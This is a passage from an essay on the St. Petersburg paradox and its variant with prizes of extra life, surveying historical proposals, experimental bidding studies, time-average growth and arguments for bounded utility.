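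The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson argued in 1837 that the fair price depends on the banker's fortune. According to Neugebauer, he put it at $N/2$ coins if the banker owns $2^N$. With the larger prizes used here, the price is roughly $N$ dollars. If the banker hands over everything after a very long run of tails, the game is worth about 31 dollars with a fortune of a billion dollars and about 41 with a trillion.

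Joseph Bertrand suggested in 1889 that the banker could pay in something less scarce, such as grains of sand or hydrogen atoms. But the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so a banker who owned all of them could offer a game worth at most about 267 atoms.

In *The Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1972) concluded that the game doesn't discredit people who value gambles by their expected payoff. Even they wouldn't pay a huge price to play, because no rational person would believe the promised prizes would be paid. The paradox depends on a gambler who does believe it, an assumption Shapley thought absurd.

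John Maynard Keynes gave the main objection in 1921, when he wrote that no sane player would pay the expected payoff "even with an honest Peter" (the banker). People also turn down short versions of the game when the experimenter can easily afford the top prize.

Shapley could dismiss Cowen and High's game in the same way, though doubts about the offer don't settle how good the prize would be.

In *Lotteries and Menus*, Shapley (1976) argued that whether utility can be unbounded doesn't depend on the St. Petersburg game. In his example, "Blank Check", people choose from a menu instead of gambling. The difficulty is presumably that someone who always wants more can't name a best amount, and someone choosing the length of their own life would have the same trouble.

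### Chances too small to count

Nicolas Bernoulli thought that Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli had missed why people won't pay 20 coins. In his view, people feel sure of winning less than that, so the large prizes don't influence them. He proposed treating very small chances as zero. His uncle Jacob Bernoulli had called such unlikely events "morally impossible" and wanted magistrates to set how unlikely an event had to be to count as one.

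Nicolas counted the prizes for only the first five tosses. With the prizes used here, each counted toss adds one dollar to the game's value, so the game is worth 5 dollars. Neugebauer collects several other proposals, including those of the French mathematicians Jean d'Alembert and Émile Borel.

| Proposed by | Chances to ignore | Value of the game (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Bernoulli | 1/64 or less | 5 |
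| D'Alembert | 1/128 or less | 6 |
| Buffon, for money | Less than 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Buffon, in general | 1/10,000 or less | 13 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | Less than 1/100,000 | 16 |
| Borel, for human affairs | Less than 1/1,000,000 | 19 |

Ignoring every chance below a fixed cut-off gives a finite value however fast the prizes grow and whatever they are, because only finitely many outcomes are left. So it also works for a game whose prizes are years of life. Merely giving small chances less weight than expected utility theory does, as the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes, may not be enough, because larger prizes can make up for the lower weight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

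Buffon set the cut-off at 1/10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, and healthy men of that age don't worry about it. He allowed a higher cut-off for money because people care less about money than about death. By that reasoning, a prize of extra life should get the stricter cut-off, which raises the value of the game from 10 units to 13.

Nicolas's cut-off for ignoring small chances can't apply to everything, because nobody would ignore a one-in-64 chance of dying this afternoon. A sensible cut-off has to fall as the stakes rise, and in Cowen and High's game the stakes rise without limit because the prizes of time keep doubling. If the cut-off falls as fast as the chances do, no outcome is ignored and the value is infinite again.

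The Stanford entry also objects that every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in $8\times10^{67}$, yet one of them always comes up, so a person can't ignore them all. The philosopher Nicholas Smith answers that the cut-off may vary from one decision to another. But he argues only that people may ignore small chances, so a player who chose not to ignore them could still pay a fortune for a ticket.

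### Neugebauer's auctions

Neugebauer tested whether people ignore small chances, which is a separate question from whether they should. The test used versions of the game with different top prizes. The prizes started at 1 euro and doubled, as in Cramer's version. If people ignore the unlikely prizes, raising the top prize beyond some point shouldn't change what they offer.

In a 2007 experiment in Hannover, 137 economics students wrote down sealed bids for a game with a top prize of 250, 1,000 or 10,000 euros, or with no stated limit. The highest bidder in each auction paid the second-highest bid with their own money and played the game for real by drawing balls from a bag. The median bid was between 1.50 and 2.01 euros in all four groups, with no significant differences between them.

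Neugebauer then used much smaller top prizes to find the cut-off. Interviewers asked 361 people in a student restaurant in Hannover how much they would pay, and over 200 students in Granada bid in auctions like the earlier ones.

| Top prize (euros) | Median offer, Hannover survey (euros) | Median bid, Granada auctions (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 3.00 | 1.58 |
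| 50 | 3.00 | |
| 64 | | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.00 | |
| 128 | | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | |
| 1,024 | | 2.00 |

Offers rose until the top prize reached 32 euros, and did not differ significantly after that. Neugebauer concluded that people ignore chances smaller than 1/32, as Nicolas Bernoulli had suggested. The survey answers were only rough guides to behaviour. When the interviewers offered to sell the game for 5 euros, only 19 of the 99 people who had said they would pay at least that much bought it.

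Diminishing utility explains the flat bids in the real-money auctions about as well as neglect does, so the auctions don't show that people ignored any of the chances. Suppose the students weighted every chance properly and judged the prizes by Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm, without adding them to what they already owned. They would then value the game with a top prize of 32 euros at 1.96 euros and the endless game at 2 euros, and no auction of this size could detect a difference of four cents. However, diminishing utility doesn't explain why the survey offers rose so steeply between 10 and 32 euros.

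### Games that pay in losses and waiting

Losses offer a better test of whether people ignore small chances. If they do, they should be keen to take a gamble whose only serious drawback is a small chance of a big loss. In *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, Cox, Kroll and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind at a German university.

In the first experiment, 15 students decided whether to play each of nine games, which had a maximum of one to nine tosses. A student who accepted the game with at most $n$ tosses received $n$ euros, then had to pay $2^i$ euros if the first heads came on toss $i$, or nothing if heads never came. The students had agreed two weeks earlier to cover losses with their own money, and the experimenters picked one of the nine decisions at random and carried it out.

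All nine games have an expected payoff of zero. Refusals rose with the number of tosses, from 6 of the 15 students for one toss to 10 for three tosses and more after that, and no student became more willing to play as the games got longer. A student who ignored chances below 1/32 should have found the longer games more attractive. In the nine-toss game, for example, such a student would overlook the four largest losses, from 64 to 512 euros, and would expect to gain 4 euros by playing.

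This result also counts against Shapley's explanation. Students who doubted that the experimenters would really collect 512 euros should have been willing to take the 9 euros and play.

The second experiment replaced money with time. Fifty students faced a wait of either 10 or 45 minutes in a cabin without books or phones. They could cut the wait by $n$ minutes by accepting a game of up to $n$ tosses, which added $2^i$ minutes if the first heads came on toss $i$. With nine tosses and a 10-minute wait, the worst result was 513 minutes, or more than eight and a half hours. Refusals again rose with the number of tosses.

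Another 36 students chose between pairs of gambles, one with a wait of 30 or 40 minutes and the other with a wait of 5 or 60 minutes. By the researchers' test, 27 of them were risk-seeking, meaning they preferred the more variable wait even when it was longer on average. Risk-seekers should accept all the St. Petersburg games. Cox and colleagues therefore concluded that neither neglect of small chances nor diminishing utility can explain the paradox.

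That seems too strong, because the students who took the risk test weren't the ones who played the games. Also, 19 of the 27 risk-seekers accepted an average of only two extra minutes for the chance of a short wait. Someone can risk an hour and still refuse a small chance of losing the whole day. The evidence against neglect is better, because it needs no assumption about how much people like risk.

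The waiting game also reverses Cowen and High's game on a small scale, taking minutes of free time from the player instead of adding minutes of life. The students treated minutes much as others had treated euros. No one knows whether people would treat extra centuries the same way.

### Growth over time

In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters rejects the expected payoff for a different reason. It averages over many imaginary players who all play at once, but a real person plays one gamble after another and carries the results forward. He uses an average over time instead.

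Suppose each round of a gamble is equally likely to double a player's wealth or cut it by 60 percent. Average wealth rises by 20 percent a round. But a win and a loss together leave the player with 80 percent of the starting amount, so anyone who keeps playing will almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

For a player with wealth $w$ who pays $c$ for a St. Petersburg ticket, Peters's growth rate per game, written for the prizes used here, is

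$$g(w,c)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln\frac{w-c+2^n}{w}.$$

The player should buy the ticket if $g$ is positive. Someone with 1,000 dollars should pay up to about 10.95 dollars, and a millionaire up to about 20.88. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm gives the same prices when the calculation includes the cost of the ticket, but Peters derives them without assuming anything about how much people enjoy money.

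Varma replied that a single random draw can replace all the tosses, leaving no time to average over. This misses part of Peters's argument. The formula averages over successive games, not over the tosses within one game, so it still applies if each game takes an instant.

Varma's objection is stronger when a person can buy the ticket only once. The formula describes long-run growth only if the player keeps meeting similar gambles, with prizes and ticket prices that grow with the player's wealth. A person who will never get another offer like this still has to decide, and it isn't obvious why they should base the decision on an imaginary series of games. The growth rate can also become infinite if the prizes grow as fast as Menger's.

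Peters and Brito use time in nearly opposite ways. Brito's argument depends on life being too short for the winner to enjoy all the money. Peters relies on the long-run average over many gambles, which is more relevant to a player who lives longer.

Prizes of extra life cause a different problem for Peters. He gets the logarithm because people can reinvest what they win, so wealth tends to multiply. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* finds that where gains add up instead, the same method gives a linear function, and a gamble is worth its ordinary expected payoff. Years of life seem to add up, because a prize of 64 years lengthens any life by 64 years. If so, Peters's method gives doubling prizes a finite value when they are money but an infinite value when they are years of life.

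### Ceilings that don't depend on time

Many economists have preferred to keep expected utility and put a ceiling on utility, and Aumann's reason for doing so does not depend on a shortage of time. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises his 1977 argument that unbounded utility would imply that some prize is worth almost certain death. If death has utility 0, a long and happy life has utility 1, and utility has no ceiling, then some prize has a utility above a million. A person should then give up the long and happy life for a slightly better than one-in-a-million chance of that prize.

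Aumann thought this could not be right. His argument also applies to Cowen and High's game, where the prize might be a million happy lifetimes in a row. Anyone who agrees with him has to say that no length of life is worth such a risk, an attitude Beckstead and Thomas call timid. Cowen and High's game makes this implication clear but doesn't refute Aumann's judgment.

Other economists derive a ceiling on utility from axioms. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a rational person as someone who ranks acts consistently, and showed that such a person behaves as if maximising expected utility. An act, for Savage, assigns an outcome to every way the world might turn out. He counted any such assignment as an act, and *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the ceiling to this assumption, combined with an endless list of events that each have some chance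 of happening.

The St. Petersburg coin supplies such a list. If utility had no ceiling, the acts would include a game with infinite expected utility and the same game with a slightly better prize for every toss. A rational person prefers the better game, but both have infinite expected utility, so expected utility can't rank them correctly. Savage's axioms guarantee that expected utility always ranks acts correctly, so utility must have a ceiling.

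Savage didn't know this when he wrote the axioms. Peter Fishburn proved it, and Savage added the result to the second edition of his book, as Richard Kennaway recounts in the discussion of a blog post, *Utility need not be bounded*. Kennaway thinks the result reveals a flaw in the axioms. Under his revised axioms, everyone Savage would count as rational is still rational, and so are some people with unbounded utility. The revised axioms allow the St. Petersburg game in a restricted role but exclude stranger games, such as one that alternates between ever larger gains and losses.

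Kennaway compares this to measuring the area under a curve. Some curves have no definite total area, and mathematicians don't conclude that there must be a largest number. One reader objected that people can have preferences about the excluded games too, so leaving them out is too easy. Kennaway answered that Savage's axioms exclude even more. This reply seems fair, and it means the ceiling depends on a debatable choice about which gambles a theory has to cover.

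The philosopher Vann McGee's case for a ceiling, which *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* presents, uses a series of bets. With the St. Petersburg coin it could go like this:

| Bet | Player loses | Player wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit if the first heads comes on toss 1 | 6 units if it comes on toss 2 |
| 2 | 7 units if it comes on toss 2 | 22 units if it comes on toss 3 |
| 3 | 23 units if it comes on toss 3 | 62 units if it comes on toss 4 |

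The series continues this way forever. Each bet has an expected gain of one unit of utility, so a player with unbounded utility should accept them all. But no matter when heads comes, the player ends up one unit worse off. If it comes on toss 3, for example, the player wins 22 units and loses 23. A ceiling on utility prevents this because the bets can't keep growing. But nobody can make infinitely many bets, and a reader of the post pointed out that the sum $-1+2-3+4-\dots$ seems to depend on how one groups the terms.

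Cox and Sadiraj (2008), in *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small*, argue that a ceiling on utility only replaces the paradox with implausible caution about large stakes, like that of the person who turns down a billion years over a tenth of a percent. They extend the dilemma to four other theories of risky choice, including cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological account. If prizes have no limit, each theory implies either a new St. Petersburg paradox or excessive caution.

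If Savage's axioms or McGee's bets do establish a ceiling, it applies to every kind of prize, including extra life.

### A game with no right price

The usual case for a ceiling starts from the premise that an infinite price is absurdly high, which some philosophers dispute. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover point out that a game that stops after ten tosses is worth 10 dollars, one that stops after eleven is worth 11, and so on. The endless game is better than all of these, so Hájek and Nover see a principled reason to pay any finite sum for it.

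The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a different objection from Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, who argue that the game has no right price. Any sum of money is too little, because the game is worth more. But something worth more than every sum of money, such as true love, is too much, because the game is certain to pay only a finite sum. So no possible outcome is exactly as good as the game. Unlike the usual argument, this one doesn't assume that infinite value is a problem.

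It applies equally well to doubling prizes of money and time. A player who values that game above any finite life, however long and rich, would give up more than a thousand or even a billion years of life to play it, but not an endless happy life, because the game never awards one.
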